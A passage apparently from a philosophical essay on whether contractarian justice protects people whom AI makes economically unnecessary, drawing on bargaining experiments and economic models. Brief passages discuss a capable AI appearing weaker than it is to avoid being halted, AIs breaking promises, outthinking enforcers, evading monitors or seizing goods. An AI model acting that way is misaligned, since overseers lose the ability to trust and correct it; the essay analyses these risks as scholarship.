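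Y rejected only 39 of the 540 proposals. Güth and van Damme report that experienced responders never rejected an offer purely for Z's sake, and conclude that proposers have no intrinsic interest in fair results. This is too strong as a general claim about people, because many people in dictator games give money away even though no one can reject their decision. But Z's 10 points were only 8 per cent of the total, much less than the average gift in Engel's study. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, but it suggests that a powerless person may do worse when someone else has a veto, because the proposer gives what he is willing to give up to the person who can object.

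The result also bears on Vanderschraaf's rule that other people should punish anyone who treats an inactive person meanly. Y could have punished the proposer on Z's behalf by rejecting the offer, but did not. However, Z would also have lost her points if Y had rejected it, and Y would not meet the same proposer again, so punishing him could not have improved his later offers to her. People in a community who meet repeatedly might behave differently.

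Later work suggests that the students were not unusual. In *Bargaining outside the lab*, Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2007) ran a three-person game with 5,132 readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit*. The readers' decisions were rather similar to those of students in the laboratory, although older participants and women cared more about equal shares. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* reviews later experiments and reports that players without a veto mostly got comparatively small amounts.

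Formal representation can affect how much a group receives. In *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (2015), a proposer divided money between herself and two groups of three people, and a committee decided whether to accept. A group needed a representative on the committee to get a significant share, but proposers treated the groups evenly only when both could veto the deal.

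### Leaving something for the next group

Future generations cannot veto what people do now. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied their position in *Cooperating with the future*, using an online game in which each group of five people stands for a generation. The first group shares a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

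Each person can leave her fair share by taking 10 units instead of 20. She gets nothing in return, because only later players benefit. The researchers called anyone who took 10 units or fewer a cooperator.

When everyone chose separately, 68 per cent of people cooperated, but in most groups a minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 still had a full pool. By the third group only 2 pools were left, and none survived to the fourth.

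The researchers then ran 20 more games in which all five people voted on how much each should take, and each received the median, the middle of the five amounts. All 20 pools survived in every generation, and the share of cooperators rose to 88 per cent.

A selfish voter would have voted for 20 units, since her group gained nothing by saving the pool. The voting rule let a majority who were willing to leave something for strangers overrule those who were not, but it gave no one a selfish reason for restraint.

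A calculation separates the effect of the rule from the change in behaviour. Suppose the groups are random, cooperators choose 10 units and everyone else chooses 20. Without a vote, one person who takes 20 brings the total to 60 and destroys the pool. The pool therefore survives only if all five cooperate, whereas three cooperators are enough with a vote.

| Share of people who cooperate | Chance that all five cooperate | Chance that at least three cooperate |
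|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

On these assumptions, most of the improvement came from the rule and would have happened even if nobody had become more willing to cooperate. The researchers think voting also reassured people who want to leave something for the future but fear that others will take it. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, they left open whether the vote made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did.

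Voting still worked fairly well when players had to take less to save the pool. Each time the researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take by 10 units, the chance of saving the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. But the vote had to bind all five players. In another version, it bound only three, and the other two chose how much to take. In simulations based on people's actual decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, and only 1.5 per cent when it bound three.

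*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 415 people. The safe limit was now 40 units, and some groups knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting kept far more pools going whether or not people knew the exact limit. Without a vote, a large share of participants took as much as they could. Another 316 people joined the study, read the instructions and answered the comprehension questions, then learned that an earlier group had emptied their pool and that they would earn no bonus.

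Measures other than voting also help. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that groups seldom provided for later ones unless members could punish one another, and that punishment was only partly successful. In an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, reported in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member was assigned to represent future people.

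Self-interest also affects restraint. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave some players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These players generally left more for the next generation, but not when the researchers also played recordings of people chatting. The researchers think the voices made the group seem larger, so players felt less likely to benefit from the resource later.

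### What the laboratory leaves out

In the 2023 experiment, a player who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up only 60 cents. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that stake size makes little difference in similar online games, but those games also involve small sums. Giving up 60 cents once is very different from paying higher taxes for decades to support people who will never work, or from leaving a valuable coalfield in the ground.

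Strangers who meet only once have little reason to worry about their reputations, so their generosity is easier to interpret. But studying them leaves out concern for reputation, which protects powerless people in ordinary life. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost* (2023) found that people think well of those who make sacrifices for future generations. A politician might therefore protect later generations for the sake of her own reputation, provided voters can see what she has done.

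The generosity in these games is also weak evidence of how people treat those they look down on, because the players had every reason to regard one another as equals. They were fellow students or fellow online workers, and usually only chance had decided who would have the power, so a dictator could easily imagine being the recipient. By contrast, the Europeans whom Hume criticised thought themselves superior to Native Americans, and many rich people believe they have earned their position.

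*Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities* (2020) points out that median voting gives every member the same payoff, whereas an ordinary majority vote could let some members share the resource and exclude the rest. Hauser and colleagues therefore showed that a majority may protect later groups when its own members share the cost equally, but they did not test whether a majority would protect one member whom it could legally leave with nothing.

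### What this means for Barry and Gauthier

The experiments are enough to reject the claim that people restrain themselves only when they expect to benefit, so Barry was not asking for something beyond human nature. But they do not show that people acted on the agreement motive. A dictator may give out of pity, or to avoid feeling mean, without asking whether the recipient could reasonably reject the division. The people in Hauser's game who wanted others to share the cost come closer to the agreement motive, but they wanted fair terms within their own group, and the later groups had no part in setting those terms.

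Gauthier had good reason not to rely on sympathy, since more than a third of dictators give nothing and many take money when they can. But his alternative does not protect people when sympathy is too weak to do so. Self-interested players would have given Z the minimum, and self-interested voters would have emptied every pool in the first generation. The pools survived because people had a concern for others that Gauthier's theory leaves out.

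We can learn from rates of giving how much protection a claim will get without enforcement, but not whether the claim exists. If Barry is right that the next group has a claim to a fair share, people who empty the pool violate that claim, however many of them there are. Universal generosity would not prove Gauthier wrong either, because he could regard everything the dictators gave as a gift that nobody was entitled to.

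When the motive is weak, protection depends on rules that bind even people who would rather ignore them. The researchers made the vote binding on all five players. When they left two players free to ignore it, either of those two could empty the pool alone. Outside the laboratory, a majority that wants to protect the powerless must be able to enforce its decision on the strong.

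## Whether AI could leave most people unable to contribute or resist

A majority can usually enforce its decisions on the strong because the strong need other people to work for them, pay taxes and serve in their armies. An AI-empowered actor is a person, firm or state that gets this labour and force from AI instead. If it needed nobody's work and feared nobody's resistance, most healthy adults would be dispensable to it.

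### A model of need, threat and care

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain over resources between people and a much more capable AI population, and asks when people would end up at least as well off as they were before AI. The answer depends mainly on three quantities:

- Independence is the fraction of its full output that the stronger party could produce without human cooperation. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 people add nothing.
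- The cost people can impose is what the stronger party would lose if bargaining failed and people fought back, as a fraction of its full output.
- Care is the weight the stronger party gives to people's welfare rather than to its own goals, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for complete devotion.

If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the stronger party is the person or group that controls it, and "care" means how much they care about everyone else. The mathematics is the same whether the stronger party is an AI or the people controlling it, so "the controller" can refer to either.

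Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−productivity × share of resources). Before AI, people had all the resources at a productivity of 1, which gives a welfare of 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources.

A controller that does not care about people will give them a fifth of the resources only if it gains more than that from their cooperation. Cooperation adds 1 minus independence, so exchange alone can secure people that fifth only while independence is below 0.8.

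| Independence | Most the controller would give for cooperation | Cost people must also be able to impose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | More than 0.2 |

At an independence of 0.9, people who could not threaten any harm would get at most a tenth of the resources, and their welfare would fall from 0.63 to 0.39. At full independence, they need to be able to inflict a loss above 0.2, unless the controller cares about them. They would then be like raiders whom a kingdom pays to stay away.

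A threat also weakens as the controller's output grows. If people can destroy 2 units, a controller that produces 10 loses 20% of its output, but one that produces 100 loses only 2%.

A controller that depends completely on people may still give them little. If it has all the bargaining power, it gives them only what they need to keep working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more. Suppose people need a twentieth of the resources to keep working, and failed talks would lead to a conflict that left them with half their pre-AI welfare. The controller can then keep them at that level, even though it could produce nothing without them.

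Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable, but does not claim to prove this. Whether AI would become more independent depends partly on what happens to human work.

### Whether AI could do all the work

Machines have often made the tasks left to people more valuable. A machine that kneads dough lets a baker sell more bread, so each hour she spends at the oven earns more. Once a machine can run the oven too, nobody will pay her more for that hour than the machine would cost.

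Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build an economic model on this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, work consists of small tasks, and machines take over the simplest first. Automation leaves fewer tasks for people, but new machines and other capital raise the value of those that remain. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it.

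Wages can also fall before that point, if automation outpaces the growth of capital and leaves too much labour for the capital available. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once capital catches up. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that people had become permanently unnecessary.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck: the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality and live performance.

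People would still earn wages, because computing is scarce and human work saves some of it. But no wage could exceed the cost of the computing that would do the same job. If £40 of computing could do a nurse's work for a day, a hospital would pay her no more than £40 a day, however rich the country became. As computing grew, labour's share of national income would fall towards zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. Restrepo adds that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land and energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Korinek and Suh instead predict that wages would collapse, partly because they start from a different economy. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that had no computing.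 In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start out with capital that is of little use without them, which keeps their wages high until machines can replace them.

A person who earns £40 a day still contributes, so on Gauthier's theory she has a place in the bargain. But a small contribution gives her little protection if she owns something that others want, as the example of the two farmers showed. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

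### Comparative advantage and human company

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that requires giving up the least valuable alternatives.

In his example, a unit of AI computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor can produce $200 by seeing the patient. The total is $1,000 if the AI sees the patient, and $2,200 if the doctor does so while the AI does the engineering. If the doctor has no other use for the hour, employing her makes sense as long as the AI's other work is worth more than $800.

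The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains don't use it, but both AI and people need energy and land. Smith accepts that if people can turn more energy directly into more AI, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others cannot afford food. Something similar happened to horses, which were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but whose owners had better uses for the land and labour needed to keep them. Smith therefore favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

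Restrepo thinks comparative advantage gives human labour a smaller role. If AI did only some of the bottleneck work, the output of that work would grow while the output of the work left to people stood still. The economy could keep growing only if it used AI for both. The forum post *on comparative advantage and agi* adds that the principle does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one or a wage people can live on. Mohseni similarly replies that comparative advantage shows human cooperation is worth something to the controller, but people need it to be worth more than the share they require.

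People may also want other people to do certain jobs, however capable machines become. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

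In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the economics of advanced AI, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine raise a different objection. They say most parents would probably still want a human teacher, but nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the school. Preferences create jobs only if somebody can pay, so if most people had lost their incomes, demand for human company would have to come from the owners of AI or from governments that taxed those owners.

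### Suppliers who can be replaced

Even if the controller needs human work, it may not need any particular person's work. Suppose a data centre cannot run without a human technician, and 1,000 people can do the job equally well. Each would take the job for slightly more than she would get without it. If one asks for £300 a day, another will offer to do it for £290, and the bidding continues until the person hired is hardly better off than those who are not.

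Mohseni proves this for two or more identical suppliers, however much the controller depends on what they supply. Suppliers gain only if nobody can undercut them, as when all 1,000 technicians join a union and keep to its terms. The same competition would affect jobs kept for humans out of nostalgia, since a rich man who insists on a human pianist can still choose among thousands.

Some people could keep their power much longer than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as its supply of chips. Even if the AI does not care about this group at all, the group stays better off than before AI until independence reaches about 0.92. When independence is only 0.5, everyone else needs a care level of 0.81 to stay better off. This is because Mohseni gives the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority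 had the small group's advantages on both points, it would need no care at 0.5 independence. The example assumes the majority's disadvantages and does not show how likely they are.

### What current evidence shows

AI can now do much longer tasks than it could recently. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, that length was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mainly software tasks, the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

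Models do less well where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks, and usually involve dealing with other people. A model that can do 27 hours of programming cannot necessarily replace a programmer for 27 hours, and we can infer little from that result about care assistants or plumbers.

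The wider economy also still depends on human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. The evidence shows that AI can do a fast-growing range of work whose results are easy to check, so the assumptions behind Restrepo's model are worth taking seriously, but it does not yet show that people in general are dispensable.

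Organisations may also be slow to use what AI can do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital may need years to change its rules, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Slow change would give people time to act while others still need their work, but it would not by itself stop AI from replacing them later.

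### Whether people could still resist

People resist mainly by withholding something. Strikers withhold work, tax rebels withhold money, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd withhold force. AI that replaces people's work therefore also weakens much of their ability to resist. If machines can unload the ships, dockers lose both their wages and the power to close the port by striking.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. A state that wants tax revenue and a motivated army has reason to educate people and give them political rights. Even a dictatorship needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse orders or let others overthrow it. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring everyone else.

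People can also withhold support by voting, and they don't have to be useful for their votes to count. A retired woman's vote counts as much as a banker's. Yet elections bind a government only if officials step down when they lose or others can force them to, and those others have often been soldiers and civil servants. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft and carry out the law, leaving voters with less influence over what the state did.

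Force is the remaining source of leverage. Hobbes thought the weak were dangerous because they could plot and form alliances. Surveillance that detected plots early and weapons that needed no human crews would undermine both. People might still sabotage power lines or data centres, but as the output of whoever controlled the AI grew, the damage would have to grow with it to remain an equally strong threat.

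Oil-funded states suggest what can happen when a government does not need its people's taxes. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, drawing on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person each year from natural resources, and the same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 in 2010, down from 263.

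Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Rulers who fear a revolt may provide public services to win support, while those who feel safe can keep the money. On this account, resistance can protect people whose work the state hardly needs. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last against a state with advanced AI, because such a state could detect most threats and return to repression once the danger had passed.

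Norway is a more hopeful example. It has saved over $300,000 per person from its oil revenue, and its people have shared in the benefits. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Oil states still employ people to run their governments and guard their rulers, so none of them shows what a state would do if it needed almost nobody.

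Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy of taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. People would depend on the state instead of employers, and the state would gain this power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment such as theirs assume uninterrupted technological progress, but a financial crisis or a war might halt it.

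People could stop the development of more independent AI while they still have the power to do so. Mohseni shows that this can leave both sides worse off than an agreement to continue and share the gains. But the controller would have to promise to keep sharing after it had become strong enough to break the promise. If people can't rely on that promise, they may do better to stop development. They would also have to know when to act, and a highly capable AI that expected them to stop it would have a reason to appear weaker than it was.

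### If only care is left

In Mohseni's model, people who can no longer contribute or threaten keep their earlier standard of living only if the controller cares enough about them. How much care this takes depends on what the controller could do with their resources.

In the example, people need a fifth of the resources. A controller with a capability of 10 that leaves them this share gives up 2 units of its own output and provides them with 0.63 units of welfare. It will do so willingly only if it values a unit of their welfare more than three times as much as a unit of its own output, which requires a care level of at least 0.76. At a capability of 100, it gives up 20 units for the same 0.63, and the minimum care level rises to 0.97.

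| Capability | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the controller has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The exact figures depend on the units in which Mohseni measures welfare and output, so 0.97 doesn't measure how kind a real person or machine must be. The upward trend depends on the assumption that the controller can always find a valuable use for more resources, but someone who wants only a comfortable life and some luxuries would soon have enough.

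Growth could also reduce the resources needed to support people. If AI made resources 50 times as productive in human hands, people would need only a fiftieth as much. A controller with a capability of 100 would again give up 2 units, and the minimum care would stay at 0.76. This is a strong objection to the claim that care must be nearly perfect, but some care would still be necessary, because a controller with none would rather keep that fiftieth for itself.

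A controller might leave people alone. If it could get everything it wanted without taking what they had, they could go on trading with one another as they did before AI, and would be no worse off even though it didn't need them. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that a controller could harm them without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Competition may also drive out controllers who care about people. Suppose some AI systems leave people a fifth of their resources while others keep everything, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish systems will spread unless their expected penalty is at least a fifth of their resources. If the penalty is half their resources, monitors must catch them at least 40 per cent of the time to stop them spreading. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on firms and governments, since those that keep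 workers out of loyalty may lose ground to rivals that do not.

Laws could require everyone to share, and could protect the savings and stocks people already own, but somebody has to enforce those laws. If machines enforce them, people's incomes depend on whoever directs the machines, or on the machines' own goals if nobody directs them.

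## Whether the theory would license AI-empowered actors to exclude people

Suppose a company's machines do nearly all its farming, mining, manufacturing and guarding. It employs a few thousand technicians, and it wants the water of a valley where 50,000 other people live. It has no use for anything these people make, and they have no means of stopping it. An argument from justice as mutual advantage seems to show that the company owes them no justice:

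1. Rules of justice bind a party only towards those from whose restraint or cooperation it gains.
2. Some AI-empowered actors would gain nothing from the restraint or cooperation of certain people, because they would neither need nor fear them.
3. Those actors would therefore owe those people no justice.

### Where the steps come from

*The Morality of Inclusion* (Buchanan 1993) distinguishes two versions of the first premise. In the negative version, people have rights because they could harm us. Buchanan finds this version in Glaucon, perhaps in Hume, and in Epicurus, who held that "nothing is just or unjust" towards creatures that could not make a compact against mutual harm. In Gauthier's positive version, justice covers people who can take part in mutually beneficial cooperation. If the valley's residents could still blow up the company's pipeline but had no work to offer, they would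 have claims under the negative version but might have none under the positive one. The premise as stated here combines the two, so it excludes only people who can neither harm us nor take part in such cooperation.

The second premise comes from economics. Restrepo, Korinek and Suh, and Mohseni describe conditions under which it could become true. They study what people would get under those conditions and don't address what anyone would owe them.

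*Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether Rawls's circumstances of justice would hold for AIs that counted as persons. Rough equality of power depends on facts about human bodies: everyone can be hurt and will die, and nobody can be in two places at once. These facts don't apply straightforwardly to artificial persons. They could also live on computing power and energy instead of food and shelter, so scarcity would affect them differently. They might therefore not need to live with others under principles of justice. In that case, the actor in the second premise could be an AI with goals of its own.

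In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier accepted that the stronger party in a very unequal relationship may have no reason to refrain from coercion. He did not conclude that AI-empowered actors would be permitted to exclude people, but this follows if we add an economic forecast that he did not make.

### No duty, permission and prediction

Even if the company owes the residents no justice, taking their water may still be wrong. Hume's laws of humanity would forbid cruelty, though they would protect the residents' property less securely than justice does. Gauthier's theory has no separate source of duties towards people outside the agreement, so it contains no moral rule that would forbid the company from taking the water.

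That is permission only in a weak sense, because the company would have no right to expect others not to interfere. A neighbouring state that sent troops to defend the valley would not be acting unjustly, unless it had agreed with the company to stay out. The residents would owe the company nothing either, and would not be acting unjustly if they robbed its warehouses.

It also does not follow that the company will take the water. It may have enough already, or its directors may be kind, as many players in the dictator game were. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to neglect citizens they no longer need, but regard this as a danger to avoid. A person can accept their prediction without thinking that such neglect is permissible.

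### Whether the proviso would protect the valley

Gauthier's proviso seems to guarantee the residents only the no-interaction baseline, which is the fields and water they would have if the company did not exist. They would have no claim to a share of what AI produces. A town that had grown up around one of the company's factories would have even less protection, because if the company replaced all its workers there, they might be no worse off than if it had never come.

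The proviso also fails to protect the residents if the company dries up their fields by taking the valley's water. The company gains from the water, not from the residents' presence, and would act the same way if the valley were empty, like the upstream polluters in Gauthier's example. It would violate the proviso if it seized grain the residents had grown, because that grain would not exist without them.

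By Gauthier's own account, the proviso loses its rationale where there is no prospect of cooperation, so even the grain may be unprotected. Allen Buchanan thought the proviso "ad hoc and thoroughly unmotivated" in ordinary cases too. In his view, Gauthier used it to soften a harsh theory by appealing to considered moral judgements, which the theory was supposed to do without. A contractarian could extend the proviso to everyone by accepting it as a moral premise. The residents would then have a claim to their grain, but the theory would rest partly on the kind of premise that Gauthier criticised others for assuming.

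### Agreements made while people still have leverage

The residents would be in a better position if the company had made them a promise while it still needed them. A constrained maximizer would keep such a promise if it was fair, and Gauthier's retired farmer can claim her pension for the same reason. People whose work and taxes now help build AI could likewise ask for a lasting share of what it produces.

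Without a promise, they may still have a weaker claim. Writing as communist states broke up and richer regions had the chance to leave poorer ones behind, Allen Buchanan noted that long cooperation can create legitimate expectations, and therefore "transitional" duties, even if nobody has a general duty to include others. Neither side may then end the cooperation abruptly, without compensating the other or making arrangements to ease the transition. A company that had employed people in the valley for 60 years could not suddenly shut them out. But this duty concerns how to end a relationship, so grandchildren who never worked for the company could hardly rely on it.

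Gauthier can also explain why the company should want to be trustworthy. Suppose it and the residents together produce 100 units a year and take 50 each. With better AI, the company could produce 1,000 alone. The residents can still refuse permission for the project, and they will unless they expect to get at least 50. If the company promises them 100 a year and they believe it, the company gets 900. If they expect it to break its promise, they will refuse, and it will still get only 50. It therefore has reason to become the sort of company that honors this promise, although it would gain more by keeping all 1,000 when the payment is due.

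This works only if the residents can judge how the company will behave, which is harder because its owners can change. An AI's promises may be even harder to assess. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that AIs are unlikely to be honourable. It compares honour with curiosity, which leads people to learn useful things. An AI could seek useful knowledge without feeling anything like human curiosity, and it might similarly keep promises when this was useful but have no sense of honour to make it keep the others.

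Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. Terms set later would reflect AI's greater bargaining power. But even an early agreement would have to bind an AI that may eventually be able to outthink its enforcers.

### Insurance against losing the race

A contractarian could also appeal to uncertainty about who will hold the power. Suppose ten companies are competing to control the most powerful AI. The winner will have 1,000 units and the others nothing. Under an insurance agreement, the winner would give each loser 50 units and keep 550. In the table, as in the example of the oil, satisfaction is assumed to be proportional to the square root of what a party has.

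| Chance of winning | Average satisfaction without insurance | Average satisfaction with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| 90% | 28.5 | 21.8 |

If all ten companies have an equal chance, they all gain from the agreement. A company whose chance is above about 46 per cent does better without it, so the companies have to agree before a clear favourite emerges. Becker's disability insurance has the same weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see how a contractarian could justify equal premiums for everyone.

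Each company offers to pay the others if it wins because one of them might win and have to pay it instead. The valley's residents are not competing, so they cannot offer this cover in return. They might still buy protection with their labour, votes or land while the companies need these. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. If they instead chose behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they would own a company or live in the valley, they would have reason to insure the residents too.

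### Rights that support trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs that pursue their own goals. They expect these goals to differ from people's by default, which would put the two sides in strategic competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. They think existing law would make the danger worse. They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts and hold property, so that people and AIs can both benefit from repeated trade, and an AI that can earn and keep money has a reason not to attack its customers.

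Suppose an AI could seize goods worth 40 units from people, who would then stop trading with it. Trade brings it 5 units a year. If it values future gains as much as present ones, it does better by trading if it expects trade to last more than eight years. If trade brings only half a unit a year, it must expect trade to last more than 80 years. If people have nothing to sell, it does better by seizing the goods, however long it expects to deal with them.

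Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal could keep the peace during a long period in which humans and AIs need each other, but like Gauthier's theory, it does not cover cases where one side has nothing to gain from cooperating with the other.

### If machines care for the old

Gauthier's chain of overlapping generations depends on old people needing the young. In Arrhenius's cornfield, the young have influence because a lifetime with cooperation is worth 27 points and a lifetime without it only 12. If a machine gave a person 7 points in every period whatever the young did, she would get 28 without them, so they could no longer influence her by threatening to stop cooperating.

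Ownership would then matter more than age. An old woman who owned the machines could ruin the soil without fearing the young. One who owned none would depend on younger people who needed nothing from her. She might have a claim to a pension for her earlier work, but a grandchild who had never found work would not.

### Attachments and rivals

The powerful may care about some of the people they do not need. On Cohen's account, if a director refuses to work with colleagues who mistreat her brother, those colleagues can come to owe him duties. If 1,000 people control the AI and each insists on protection for 100 others, this covers at most 100,000 people. The total might reach 10 million if each of those could add another 100, and one more round could bring it to a billion, but only the original 1,000 have bargaining power, and their concern is likely to weaken at each step. The director, for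 example, may insist on her brother's safety but care little about his old schoolfriends.

Actors who care about people may also each leave it to the others to help them. If five companies all want the valley to have water, each would prefer one of the others to supply it. Mohseni finds the same problem among AIs that care about people to some degree, since a gift from one satisfies the others too. A single well-aligned AI may therefore not be enough to keep people above their earlier standard of living.

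Competition helps people who have something to offer. If each resident could add £10 a day to a company's output, two companies competing for workers might bid wages up towards £10 a day, and residents could leave whichever company treated them worse. If the residents could add nothing, neither company would bid for their labour.

Each company might still want to keep the valley's water from the other. They could agree to leave it alone, much as rival states may agree to respect a neutral country between them. But they could also agree to take half each, which would give both more water.

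### Agreements to exclude

The philosopher Charles Mills thought that agreements among dominant groups explained much of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people had an actual agreement, often only implicit, to enforce white supremacy. Its moral terms required them to value white lives more highly, its political terms kept power from everyone else, and its terms about belief required them to see themselves as intellectually superior. Carole Pateman had made a similar argument about men and women in *The Sexual Contract*. Both used the idea of a contract to explain oppression and condemn it.

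The argument about the valley starts with people who are already weak, whereas in Mills's account the agreement itself helps to make them weak. Owners of AI could agree to sell their best systems only to one another and to undermine the elections that let other people tax them. The owners might then call those people unproductive, even though the owners' rules had made it harder for them to produce.

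A contractarian can reply that racial and sexual exclusion was irrational, because everyone could have benefited from cooperating fairly with the people excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply, but adds that if contracts excluding people by race or sex did prove rational, the theory would seem to justify racism and sexism, which would count against it. The reply is weaker than it looks, since farmer A gained more from enslaving B than from cooperating fairly. AI would weaken it further, because excluding people who have nothing to contribute gives up no benefits of cooperation.

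Mills thought philosophers could rescue contract theory by starting from existing injustice and asking how people should end it. But he also assumed that people are moral equals, so his proposal is contractualist.

### Whether being dispensable is a choice

Even if nobody intends to exclude anyone, people choose the arrangements that determine whose abilities are useful. Allen Buchanan returned to this subject in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), written with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. As Arneson explains their argument in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, whether a person counts as able or disabled depends on how her traits fit the existing scheme of cooperation, a point Wikler had made in 1979. People design these schemes and can change them, so a theory of justice must also consider which scheme they should choose.

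Suppose a hospital company can buy either software that helps 10,000 nurses treat more patients or a system that replaces them. Whether the nurses became more valuable or dispensable would depend on which one the company bought, since their abilities would be the same either way. The second premise describes the nurses' position after that choice and takes the choice for granted.

The software would produce 1,000,000 units, of which the nurses would get 600,000 and the company 400,000. The replacement system would produce 1,200,000. The company could install it, keep giving the nurses 600,000, and be 200,000 better off than with the software. So if the nurses are parties to the choice of scheme, there is a bargain from which everyone gains. This defence is more promising than an appeal to the company's kindness, because the nurses can still contribute when the company makes its choice.

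But Gauthier measures gains from the no-interaction baseline, not from what each side has now. Suppose the nurses could earn 200,000 without the company. If the company may end the partnership and run its machines alone, it owes them nothing for the 400,000 they lose. They would need either a further reason why it may not leave, such as a transitional duty, or the power to stop it.

There is also a case for the more productive system. Buchanan and his co-authors accepted that each person has a "morally legitimate interest" in access to the most productive scheme she can take part in. The extra 200,000 units might pay for treatment that saves lives. They did not settle how to balance this interest against inclusion, but tentatively suggested that the first priority might be to bring as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation.

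Arneson replies that no particular level of participation has this special importance, and that bringing some people up to a given level could cost enormous sums. He also denies that the problem is new, since dividing benefits fairly already requires us to compare different schemes. He would compare them by how well people's lives go, giving more weight to gains for those who are worse off. On this view, the company might be right to replace the nurses if they could still live well. Someone who values participation for its own sake would count the nurses' loss of work as a further harm.

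### A refutation or an unwelcome truth

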